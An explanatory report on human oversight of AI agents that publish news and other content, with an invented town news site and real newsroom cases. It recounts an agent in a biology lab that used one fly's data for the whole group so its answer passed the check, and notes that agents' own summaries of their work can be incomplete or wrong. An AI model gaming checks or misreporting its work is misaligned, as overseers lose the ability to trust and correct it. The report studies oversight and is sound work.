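# Do Humans Meaningfully Oversee What AI Agents Publish?

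## What is agent-produced content, and where can a person step in?

Agent-produced content is text or computer code that an AI agent has mostly selected and worded. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a publishing account, which plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it instructions and can stop it. Operators now use agents to produce news stories, social media posts, scientific papers and software, often under a person's name or with a promise that a person reviews the work. In practice, some operators read every item before it is published, and others read none.

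### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot answers when someone asks. A reporter might paste in her notes, request four hundred words, read the draft and decide whether to use any of it. The text isn't published unless she publishes it. An agent with the right tools can publish text itself. Given an aim such as "cover the town council", it can open the council's website each morning, pick a document, draft a story and put it online.

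*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, distinguishes agents from language models with an example from finance, where a language model can describe an investment strategy and an agent can place the trades. An agent's tools determine what it can do, and how much it does without asking depends on how people have configured it. A chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, whereas an agent can do harm directly. By default, a chatbot's text passes through a person before it reaches the public, but an agent's text does so only if somebody decides to put a person there.

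There is no agreed definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, noted that even the leading companies differ, with OpenAI stressing the independent completion of tasks and Anthropic the model's control over its own process and tools. Staufer and colleagues included a system in their index of 30 products only if it worked with little supervision, pursued a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, changed something in its surroundings, and coped with vague instructions. The last requirement separates agents from older programs that fill a fixed template with football scores or weather data. At a conference covered in the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2025* (2025), the AI expert David Caswell explained that agents are less likely than ordinary software to fail when their input is unusual.

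### How much published text machines write

Several teams have measured how much of the web contains machine-written text. The largest recent estimate is from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026). In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, they put the share of webpages with text that a language model had written or edited at about 24% in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). They analysed 5.1 million pages, in many languages, from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies much of the open web roughly once a month. They ran the pages through detectors, programs that look for word patterns typical of language models, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They used pages from before 2022, when hardly any machine-written text existed, to estimate how often the detectors raise false alarms, and labelled test texts to estimate how much they miss. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked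 sites (mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages) and 11.6% on the most-linked.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a much lower share, 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. They used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, so the gap probably comes from differences in corrections, cut-offs and choice of pages. Bestvater and colleagues counted only the pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for what it misses and excluded pages with very little text.

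Signs of AI are more common in new material than on the web as a whole. Pew Research Center found them in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but cautioned that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, put the share for new English-language articles at half in early 2026 and found that it had barely moved for five quarters. That is compatible with the steady rise in the overall share, because each year's new articles add to a stock of older, human-written pages. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found a much lower share in newspapers, about 9% of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025.

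None of these figures measures agent-produced content. Detectors respond to wording, which is much the same whether a reporter checked a chatbot's draft before using it or an agent posted the text without review. Graphite did not test its detectors on AI drafts that a person had edited. We don't know how much of the 24% had any human supervision.

### One news item, from instruction to correction

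Publishers that use agents tend to split the work among several, each with a narrow job. In *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting*, the journalist Charlotte Tobitt described an experiment at a Belgian publisher with around 25 titles. Commissioning agents choose stories to suit each title, a writing agent drafts them, and other agents find pictures and check for legal problems and factual errors. A person then reviews the result and publishes it.

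The Tarnbridge Post, an invented example of such a site, covers one small town and publishes sixty items a day. Nora Lind runs it alone. On Monday the council posts a long committee paper recommending that the swimming pool close for nine months from 1 March to replace the roof. On Tuesday evening the councillors postpone the decision until April, but the council will not post the minutes for another ten days. The agents start work at six on Wednesday morning.

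Lind had her first chance to intervene when she wrote the instructions on what to cover, how many sources a story needs, and what never to publish. A rule has a wider effect than anything else she can do because it applies to all sixty items. "Call a proposal a proposal until the council has voted" would have prevented the error in the pool story, but she would have had to think of it beforehand. If nobody writes any rules, the agents follow the defaults of the underlying model, which no one chose with Tarnbridge in mind.

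She can also choose the sources. Someone who knows that this council publishes its papers before meetings and its minutes long after would add the clerk's phone number or the video of the meeting to the list. If the agents search on their own, they find the committee paper and a regional site's rewrite of it, which satisfy a two-source rule even though all the information comes from the same paper.

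The agents then select sixty of the two hundred new documents. They take the one about the pool but reject a two-line notice that a school bus will stop running. Lind could rescue the notice if she looked through the rejects, but nobody later in the chain can, because every later check covers only stories that exist, and readers can't complain about a story they don't know is missing. This may well be the hardest loss in the chain to notice. An editor at the Austrian news agency APA made a related point in the Reuters Institute's *Key AI concepts to grasp in a new hybrid journalism era* (2025): a newsroom that lets software choose sources, stories and angles has granted it agency, even if everyone there still calls it an assistant.

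The writing agent produces "Tarnbridge pool to close for nine months". A reporter would have phoned the pool manager, quickly learned of the postponement, and spoken to the people affected. A conversation with the person affected was missing in a real case at the British publisher Reach. Its drafting tool found a plan to demolish a café on page 33 of a planning document, and the woman who runs the café learned of the plan once the story was on Facebook. Reach's chief content officer recounted the case in Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis* (2026).

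A checking agent now compares the Tarnbridge draft with its sources. The pool, the roof, the nine months and the 1 March date all match, so the story passes. The check shows only that the draft agrees with Monday's paper, and doesn't cover what happened on Tuesday. A person's role at this stage is mostly indirect. Lind can read the drafts that the checker flags and decide how doubtful a claim must be to get flagged. She can also occasionally submit a draft with a planted mistake, because otherwise she can't tell how reliable a pass is.

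Approval is the last point at which anyone can stop the story before readers see it. She sees the finished story and a button to approve it. She can fix an awkward sentence by reading the story alone, but she has to open the committee paper to find the word "recommends", which may make her wonder how the vote went. Whether she gets that far depends on her time, her knowledge of the council and what the screen shows her.

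Publishing also involves choosing the hour, the headline, which name to attach, whether to send an alert to phones and whether to tell readers that AI produced the item. Lind could hold the story until the town hall opens at nine. If the software publishes immediately, the alert goes to four thousand phones, and other sites may copy the story before she is awake.

At 8.40 the secretary of the swimming club writes in. Somebody has to read the message, ring the council, correct the story and tell the people who got the alert. Otherwise the error stays up and can be repeated in later stories. Press Gazette reported that The Independent has an in-house agent that offers its journalists background from a forty-year archive, and the journalists decide whether to use it. If the uncorrected pool story were in an archive like that, an agent would keep offering the story's account of the closure as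 background for years.

### What readers can take a name to mean

If the pool story appears under a person's name, readers may conclude that she wrote it, checked it, or answers for it, meaning that she will deal with mistakes and take the consequences. A person can do one of these without the others, but they are easy to treat as one because a single reporter on a small paper might have done all three.

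Suppose Lind pays a freelancer to write the story himself from the committee paper. He phones nobody to check it and has no say in it after selling it, and the swimming club's complaint goes to Lind. Now suppose the agents write the story, and Lind asks a retired council clerk to compare the draft with the paper and phone the town hall. His call reveals the postponement. He has checked the story but written none of it, and he isn't answerable to readers if he misses another mistake. In a third case, the agents write and publish the story while Lind is asleep, and the site lists her as responsible editor. She has neither written nor checked the story, but she still has to answer for it when the complaint arrives.

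A person named in a byline can have approved a story and be accountable for it while having done hardly any of the writing. The founder of the American site RuntimeWire fed a conference transcript into a system that researched, drafted, edited and fact-checked a story, which then ran with his name in the byline, according to Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*. He made the decision to publish himself and accepts responsibility for everything on the site.

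"Wrote it" can mean making the editorial decisions or controlling the text. The APA editor distinguished the two and called the result "distributed authorship". Lind could choose the pool story and its angle and leave the sentences to an agent, or she could let an agent choose the subject and write every sentence herself. The editor's piece, from early 2025, also said that any "AI-written" article still depends on human prompts, edits and final review. That no longer holds everywhere. An Italian site now publishes without human review beforehand, according to Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026), which summarizes a later Reuters Institute report.

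### Four ways to arrange the human part

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argued in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities, so a highly capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. They ranked agents by the user's role, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their "operator", a narrower use of the word, directs all the work, while an observer can read the logs and press an emergency switch. Lind could run her agents, unchanged, under any of the following arrangements.

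She could approve every item before it is published. At two minutes each, sixty items a day would take two hours. Her name can then honestly mean that she checked each story, provided she reads it before approving it. Feng and colleagues listed "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of agents that only ask for approval.

She could instead check a random sample of six of the sixty stories before publication. She would then have a one in ten chance of reading the pool story. If three of the day's sixty stories contain a serious mistake, there is about a 72% chance that she reads none of the three. Over ten such days, the chance that she reads none of the bad stories falls to about 4%. Sampling is therefore a decent way to learn how often the agents go wrong, but it gives little protection to any particular reader or swimming club. She can improve the odds by always reading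 the risky stories, such as those that name a private person, and sampling the rest.

Or she could write the rules and handle complaints without reading anything before it is published. The Italian site works this way. Arab48 reported that its publisher bans crime and court stories, normally requires two independent sources, promises to reply to objections within 48 hours and decides on corrections himself. His name means that he answers for the site. Readers have to find the errors, and they are good at finding only some kinds. Tarnbridge's swimmers will spot a false closure notice within hours, but nobody will write in about the missing school bus notice before the bus fails to come.

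Finally, Lind might sell the site to a buyer who keeps her name on it. She would no longer see the stories, be able to change the rules or have a password. This is nominal oversight, a formal human role without the means to find or stop errors. The line under the headline would be the same as when she read everything. Her oversight could also become nominal without a sale. If she keeps pressing the approval button but stops reading, the site will log sixty human approvals a day, and the pool story will be published just as it would have been without her.

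## What makes human oversight real rather than nominal?

Approval alone doesn't show whether the person who gave it could have spotted a mistake, so researchers who study oversight have tried to identify what that person needs. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists four components of supervising an AI agent: knowledge, observation, control and intervention.

Knowledge means understanding what the agents can do and how they tend to fail. Lind needs to know, for instance, that her agents may report a committee's recommendation as a decision. Observation means seeing the work as well as the result, including which documents the agents opened and what they assumed. Control means setting limits, such as which websites they may use and which actions need her consent. Intervention means pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down the work before the damage spreads. It is close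 to useless without the other three, because Lind can't make good use of a pause button if she can't tell that the story is wrong. Oversight is meaningful when the supervisor has enough knowledge, view of the work, control and time to change the outcome.

Passi and Singh found that the companies building agents mostly offer ways to intervene and sometimes to control, but neglect knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done, and agents that finish a job without interrupting anyone tend to do better in the market.

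### Right answers by the wrong route

An agent can go wrong when it turns a person's goal into a plan or when it carries out the plan. Passi and Singh call the space between the request and the action the goal-plan-execution gap. Lind's agents went wrong in this way when they met the two-source rule, which was meant to ensure independent confirmation, by using the committee paper and a rewrite of it.

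Passi and Singh saw a similar failure in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks. One task used recordings of fruit flies made while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

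Lind could miss a useless rule for the same reason. On most days the committee paper is accurate, and a story with only one real source turns out to be true. She might check a month of stories against the facts and conclude that her two-source rule works, even though it has never prevented anything.

Passi and Singh divide oversight by when it happens. Steering happens before the agent starts and consists of instructions and limits. The laboratory team argued about how much of the scientific method to put in the instructions. The agent had to guess when they included too little, but if they included too much, the scientists had already done the interesting part of the work themselves, and few of their colleagues would go to that trouble for every task.

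Real-time monitoring is hard because agents often work faster than anyone can follow. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few informative cues instead of everything. The laboratory's lead researcher had one for a task about walking flies. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on his graph don't move in opposition, something has already gone wrong. A comparable cue for Lind would be a screen that shows the draft's "to close" beside the committee paper's "recommends". Both cues can miss errors. The researcher also described an error that shifts every label by one video frame, which can leave the lines alternating as they should, and Lind's screen would not show Tuesday's postponement.

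One problem with post-hoc auditing, the review of finished work, is the amount of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer. If each of Lind's sixty stories produced a log that long, she would have more than 430,000 words to read every day. She could ask the agents for shorter explanations, but those can be incomplete or wrong.

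The laboratory cases come from a single team whose members were looking for faults and had the expertise to recognise them. They show how a good result can conceal a fault, but not how often this happens. A small news site probably has less chance of finding such a fault.

### Attention, motives and blame

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning she can change what happens, and epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation to choose the right action. She also needs self-control, which includes keeping her attention on the task, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. Without these last two, a reviewer who has all the information and controls she needs may still be too tired to use them, or prefer not to find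 anything. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on what could go wrong.

An overseer's self-control can fail through no fault of their own. Sterz and colleagues pointed out that some monitoring jobs are so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Better agents can make this worse, because people have less reason to stay alert when almost everything is fine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argued that overseeing also erodes the skills it requires. Much of the paper's evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so the size of the effect on editors is uncertain.

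An overseer's intentions can also conflict with the job. If Lind's income depends on publishing sixty stories a day, every story she holds back costs her money. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not benefit from approval, which is hard to arrange at a one-person site. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could encourage the right intentions, but accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

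According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for how she does the job. Someone who lacks any one of these is not responsible, even if the byline suggests she is, but the public may still blame her. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they could hardly control, which protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

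Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though the control room's design had helped cause the error. Lind would be in a similar position if her checking agent reported that every fact in the pool story matched its sources.

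Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are most exposed right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. In the Therac-25 case, months of inquiry had come first. With only a handful of well-known cases, we can't tell how often operators take the blame.

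Philosophers working on autonomous weapons have tried to keep control and responsibility together through a concept they call "meaningful human control", which has two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system satisfies tracking if its behaviour would change with the human reasons that matter in the situation and with the facts on which those reasons depend. The agents in the pool story fell far short of this condition because they had read only Monday's paper, and would have written the same headline whether the councillors approved, rejected or postponed the closure.

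Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to both understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them to account for its effects. The same person must meet both conditions. Suppose the company that sold Lind the software knows that its agents confuse proposals with decisions, but regards accuracy as the customer's responsibility. Lind accepts that responsibility, but believes the agents can tell the difference. Nobody then meets both conditions.

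### When a human reviewer is an excuse

Requiring a human reviewer can make a bad system easier to adopt, as Green (2021) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Some required "meaningful" oversight, but none defined it.

Green's first criticism was that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, and when they do overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing. But Green also cited a study in which child-welfare staff overrode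 many of an algorithm's errors.

His second complaint was that the promise of human review reassures the public without fixing the system. Officials can praise the software's accuracy when they buy it and blame the reviewer when it fails. After a false facial recognition match led to a man's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) repeats an earlier warning that the human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell".

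Green's evidence about human ability applies only partly to publishing. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, but Lind can phone the town hall and ask whether the pool is closing. If she makes the call, she has a much better chance of correcting the software than the judge. The complaint about reassurance applies fully. A statement that an editor reviews every story could persuade readers to trust a site whose agents are unreliable, and it gives the owner someone to blame.

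Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it, and then get public approval. A publisher could apply the first step by testing its reviewers before it advertises them.

### Five signs to ask for

An outsider, such as a reader or an advertiser, could ask a publisher for the time a reviewer spends on each item, the share of items she changes or rejects, the share of planted errors she catches, proof that she can stop publication, and a record of who decided what. Mitchell and colleagues proposed similar measures for overseers of agents in general. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what people detect, how well they intervene and what happens afterwards, instead of noting that an approval button exists.

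Review time is the easiest measure to collect. If Lind approves sixty stories in five minutes, she can't have read them carefully, but taking two hours wouldn't prove that she had, since a page can stay open while she does something else. An average also hides how she divides her time. If she approves fifty stories in ten seconds each and spends eleven minutes on each of the other ten, the average is still about two minutes. That could be neglect or a sensible choice of where to look. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, although practice can also make a reviewer faster. They also suggest recording whether a reviewer seeks more information when the stakes rise, which for Lind might mean opening the committee paper or ringing the clerk.

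A low rejection rate may mean that the drafts were good or that Lind didn't check them. A high rate is also inconclusive, because she may only be changing commas. Sterz and colleagues noted that people in badly designed oversight jobs sometimes override a system just to feel needed, while those who must file a report on every override may let errors through. Some of the guidance Green reviewed treats too much agreement with an algorithm as a sign that no human is really deciding. Under such a rule, a reviewer could look diligent by rejecting good drafts at random. To interpret the rate, someone else has to check a sample of the site's published stories. If that person finds three serious mistakes from a day when Lind rejected nothing, good drafts don't explain her low rate.

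Planted errors test the reviewer more directly, because the person who plants them knows what the reviewer should find. The result depends on which errors are chosen. Lind may catch every wrong date and still not notice that a story leaves out a postponed vote. A small test can also overstate a reviewer's skill. Someone who catches three errors in four will catch all ten in a test of ten about once in eighteen tries. Mitchell and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it, and of managers using the results for workplace surveillance. A publisher also needs a way to hold back any planted error that the reviewer misses, or it will mislead its own readers. Errors planted in drafts can't test whether the agents overlooked a story entirely. Testing that would require slipping an important notice into the incoming documents and seeing whether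 it surfaces.

A reviewer may have formal power to stop publication but no effective way to use it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that seem to work but make no real difference, such as a broken stop button. A publisher's equivalent would be a "hold" button that delays a story for ten minutes before the software posts it anyway. A manager who routinely reverses the reviewer's decisions has the same effect. An outsider could test the control by asking the site to hold a story on the spot, though this would not show whether the reviewer knows when to use it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or demand that it redo the work.

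A record of decisions can name the wrong person. If a colleague uses Lind's account, the log will show her approvals on her day off. If the log lists only the final approval, people are also more likely to blame whoever gave it, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. The log should include who wrote the rules, who set the target of sixty stories and who chose the software. An agent's own summary of what it did isn't a substitute for a log, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing such summaries with the raw log of the agent's actions.

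Of the five, the two most useful to an outsider are the catch rate for planted errors and a demonstration that the reviewer can stop a story. To protect anyone, a reviewer must both notice errors and be able to hold the story.

### The four arrangements under the test

The table shows what an honest publisher could produce under each of the four arrangements for Tarnbridge.

| Sign | Approves every item | Checks six of sixty | Sets rules, handles complaints | Lends her name |
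|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | About two minutes | Some for six, none for 54 | None before publication | None |
| Changes and rejections | For every story | For the six only | Corrections after publication | None |
| Planted errors | In any draft | In the sampled drafts | In documents the agents read | Nobody to catch them |
| Power to stop | Any story beforehand | The six, or all the agents | All the agents; removal afterwards | None |
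| Record of decisions | Each approval | Each check and what followed | Dated rules and corrections | A name without decisions |

Approving every item provides the most evidence, but Lind can't provide all of it alone. She would recognise any error she planted herself, so she needs an outsider, perhaps the retired council clerk, to choose the errors and check some of the published stories.

When an editor checks a random six of 60 stories, much depends on what she does after finding a mistake. Correcting only that story protects only its readers. If she finds that the agents mistook a proposal for a decision, she can also improve the rest by searching the other 54 for the same mistake and rewriting the rule.

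When the person overseeing the agents relies on rules and complaints, an outsider has to test the rules, for example by giving the agents a police report to see whether a ban on crime stories holds. The time between a complaint and a correction also matters, as does whether the correction reaches the people who received the original alert.

If she merely lends her name, none of the signs of real oversight are present. The new owner might still produce a complete log of approvals by pressing the approval button under her account, and only a planted error or a live demonstration would expose that.

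### Does an editor have to read every page?

A newspaper's editor-in-chief doesn't read every page, but few people would call her oversight nominal. She appoints the staff, sets standards, decides the hard cases and takes responsibility for mistakes. Perhaps Lind does enough if she writes good rules and corrects errors promptly.

There are good reasons for this. Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each action, and Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if someone has to review everything they do. Reading sixty routine notices may also leave Lind too tired to think carefully about the one that needs it. Mitchell and colleagues treat an expert's attention as scarce and would reserve it for decisions that require human judgement.

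But an editor-in-chief can leave a page unread because other people have read it. A reporter phones the pool manager, a subeditor asks whether the vote took place, and either can raise doubts with her. When agents replace those people, she may work as before while nobody does the checking she relied on. An agent could do part of this checking if Lind gave it the video of the meeting, but not if it only compared the draft with the same committee paper.

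Corrections also undo less of the harm from some stories than from others. The swimmers can put up with a false closure notice for a morning, but a named resident who is falsely reported as arrested might lose his job before anyone corrects the story. The Italian publisher's ban on crime and court stories makes sense because it prevents his agents from making many of the errors that a correction can't repair.

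Rules and corrections can therefore be meaningful oversight of a site, but only under demanding conditions. The operator has to check a sample of published stories, because readers complain only about errors they can see. She has to change the rules when the sample reveals a fault, be able to stop the agents at any hour, and keep them off subjects where a mistake does lasting harm. Lind could do all this without reading the pool story before it appeared, but she could not honestly tell readers that she had reviewed it.

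## What does a byline say when a machine wrote the article?

A byline implies that the person named wrote the article, checked it and takes responsibility for it. When software writes the article, any or all of those claims can be false.

Some early newsroom software had its own byline. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, introduced the "Miami Herald Bot" in 2021 to write about home sales, according to *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*, an article on the media news site TheWrap. McClatchy told readers on the website of the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, one of its papers, that its AI tools had "appropriate, clear bylines".

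The technology site CNET was less open about using AI. Its owner began using AI to write articles without announcing it, and more than half of the 77 articles had significant errors, according to Techdirt's hostile commentary *The AI Journalism ‘Revolution’ Continues To Go Poorly*. The owner paused the project in 2023 after a backlash. According to Techdirt, the owner had spent more on editors to fix the articles than it saved by using the software.

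### A reporter's name on a machine's rewrite

In early 2026 McClatchy started giving its newsrooms a "content scaling agent", which uses Anthropic's model Claude to turn published stories into new ones. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* described how an editor imports a story, picks up to five target audiences and receives a version of 200 to 1,500 words, a bulleted summary or a video script. The Miami Herald used it to produce a 212-word version of a reporter's nearly 1,100-word article about a supermarket chain that might remove its customers' weighing scales. Despite its name, the tool is closer to a chatbot than an agent, because an editor starts each rewrite and the company says people review the result before publication.

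Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, gave staff the main reason at a meeting in March: "We need more stories and we need more inventory." Inventory usually means pages that can carry advertisements. He also wanted reporters' names on the rewrites to show "authority" to Google, whose algorithm changes have taken away much of publishers' traffic. What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* relayed a report that McClatchy was trying to make up for a $34 million drop in revenue. A negotiator for the company told one union that the tool would leave journalists more time for original reporting.

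The credit that readers saw depended largely on the union contract and gave little indication of how carefully anyone had checked the story. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, credited "reporting by" the original reporter and described the story as "produced with AI assistance". The Miami Herald, where the contract gives reporters control over their bylines, used "produced using AI based on original work by". Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said that reporters with no contractual right to withdraw their names would have to leave them on. Reporters with that right could withdraw their names, but the company would still use their work.

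At the Sacramento Bee, 31 of the union's 35 members wrote to management on 27 March to withhold their bylines from all such rewrites. CapRadio (2026), a public radio station, reported the number as more than 30 of the paper's 40 journalists. "We don't want the public to think we have anything to do with it," the union's vice chair, Ariane Lange, told TheWrap. No rewrite had yet run under a Bee reporter's name, and the executive editor promised on 1 April that none would. Later that month, the unions at the Bee, the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star filed formal grievances alleging that McClatchy had broken their contracts by introducing a major new technology without enough notice.

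Reporters at the Bee still had to check the rewrites. In April the paper used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against the congressman Eric Swalwell, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The original story's reporters reviewed the new version but missed the mistake, according to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review. The paper removed the line but published no correction. A McClatchy executive replied that the journalists had confirmed the article as factual, and that an editor later found it unclear which witness had made a statement. These reviewers knew the subject and had the original material, so they were better placed than most to catch the error. The column suggested that the tool had given them the extra work of looking for mistakes they would not have made themselves.

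A byline can imply that the named reporter wrote the article, checked it, and answers for it. When her name stays on an AI rewrite, she did the reporting but didn't write the new text. Someone may have checked the rewrite, as happened at the Bee, where the checkers' names did not appear. A note on such rewrites, quoted by the conservative site RedState in *McClatchy News Gives in to the AI Content Ogre* (2026), says only that "our journalists" reviewed and edited them. The claim that the reporter answers for the article is the weakest of the three, because she is in a poor position to do so if she can't refuse the byline and her editors can publish without her consent. She may still get the angry phone calls, which puts her in a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for something she had little control over.

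Vetter described a better arrangement at the Wichita Eagle and Raleigh's News & Observer. She said reporters there rework the drafts so heavily that they use an ordinary byline and see no need to mention AI. If so, all three claims could be fair, but management's word is the only evidence of how much the reporters rework the drafts.

McClatchy has told readers that people review all work that uses AI, but it resisted making a similar promise to its staff. CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reported on contract talks in the Pacific Northwest, where the union wanted editorial review of any content created by generative AI. The company crossed out that requirement and suggested reviewing only content "substantially" created by AI. The two sides later reached a tentative agreement that requires human involvement when AI content relies substantially on a reporter's work. In April, McClatchy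 also stopped automatically adding an AI disclaimer to drafts designed for Google, leaving reporters to add it by hand.

### A reporter who signs off a machine's draft

At the Cleveland Plain Dealer, a reporter gathers the facts, AI software turns the material into a story, and the reporter gives final approval, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The robot byline is quietly disappearing*. The newspaper generally gives the reporter the byline unless the human contribution is extremely small.

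If the reporter reads the draft properly, she has checked it and can answer for it, though she didn't write it. She attended the meeting, so she can check the draft much better than Nora Lind, who has only the draft and the council's papers. The reporter will remember, for example, that the councillors postponed the vote.

The arrangement depends on how much time the person named in the byline has. Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune, used AI to produce more than 600 stories in six months, according to Fast Company Middle East, or eight months, according to TheWrap. That is about four per working day. Someone who does little else could check four short articles a day, but would have trouble doing much original reporting for each.

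In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter, found her byline on a story that Cleveland.com, the Plain Dealer's website, had published while she was on her honeymoon. She said she had not written or reviewed any of it, and that it used none of her earlier reporting. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mistakes and scandals, records the site's explanation that someone had added her name in error. Whatever the cause, the site could attach a reporter's name without her approval, so a byline there isn't proof that the reporter approved the story.

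The site changed the credit to "Cleveland.com Express Desk". A reader who looks up the desk's biography learns that it uses AI tools and that staff review and edit the results.

### A label in place of a name

In December 2025 Business Insider started a month-long pilot of stories under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". Human editors oversaw the stories, which included political briefs and items on subjects such as the deaths of chief executives and the latest lottery jackpot. The editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told TheWrap for *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* that these were quick stories that further reporting would not add much to.

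This label was accurate about who did the writing, and Business Insider says people supervised the stories, so someone probably checked them. But readers couldn't tell from the byline who had checked them or how. The company remained answerable as publisher, but it named no individual. That may be enough for a wrong lottery number, since any editor can look up the result and correct it. A mistake in an obituary is more delicate, because the family may want to speak to someone who knows how it happened.

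The "AI" in the label matters a good deal because readers could otherwise take "Express Desk" to mean a team of reporters working quickly, and few are likely to open the desk's biography to check.

### Names with nobody behind them

Brown Brothers Media bought established websites, including Space Daily and VegOut, and filled them with machine-written articles under the names of people who did not exist. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the technology site Futurism, put the output at many thousands of articles a month. According to a Romanian translation of the investigation, Ziua News' *Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (2026), it found more than 50 invented writers and a staff of only about a dozen, including the three founders. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann,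 2026) reported that one of Space Daily's listed authors was a NASA engineer whom the company had made up.

An invented person can't write, check or answer for an article. The false credentials made this worse, because a reader who thinks an engineer wrote an article about rockets has a reason to check it less carefully. Some evidence suggests that nobody else was checking either. A Space Daily article from April 2026 opened with "Now I have all the verified sources I need," a sentence that the model had evidently addressed to its user and that anyone who read it before publication would have removed.

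Justin Brown, one of the founders, admitted that contributor bylines before May 2026 "did not identify real people" and that some biographies contained false credentials. "That was wrong," he said in a statement that Tobitt reproduced. The company said it had stopped using those names in May and had begun to correct or remove the old articles. It also said that human editors now approved everything and that named bylines belonged to real contributors who took responsibility for their work.

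Futurism doubted that much had changed. It found what looked like fully machine-written articles credited to "VegOut Editorial Team" and "Space Daily Editorial Team". These included personal essays, which is odd because a team has no personal life to write about. Some bylines apparently named real people but appeared on an implausible number of stories each week. Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company had stopped publishing by the end of September, at least for the time being.

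Clickout Media did something close to what the buyer of the Tarnbridge Post did with Lind's name. The company buys publications and earns money from links to casinos. Ben Touati wrote for several of its sites until he lost his job in March 2026. According to *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026), on 26 May he found articles on one of the sites under his byline that he had not written. They had gone up day after day, between about 5:30 and 7 a.m. Touati concluded from strange tags in the pages that AI had written them, but there is no independent confirmation. Clickout said it uses "AI-assisted content where appropriate in tandem with human checks and edits".

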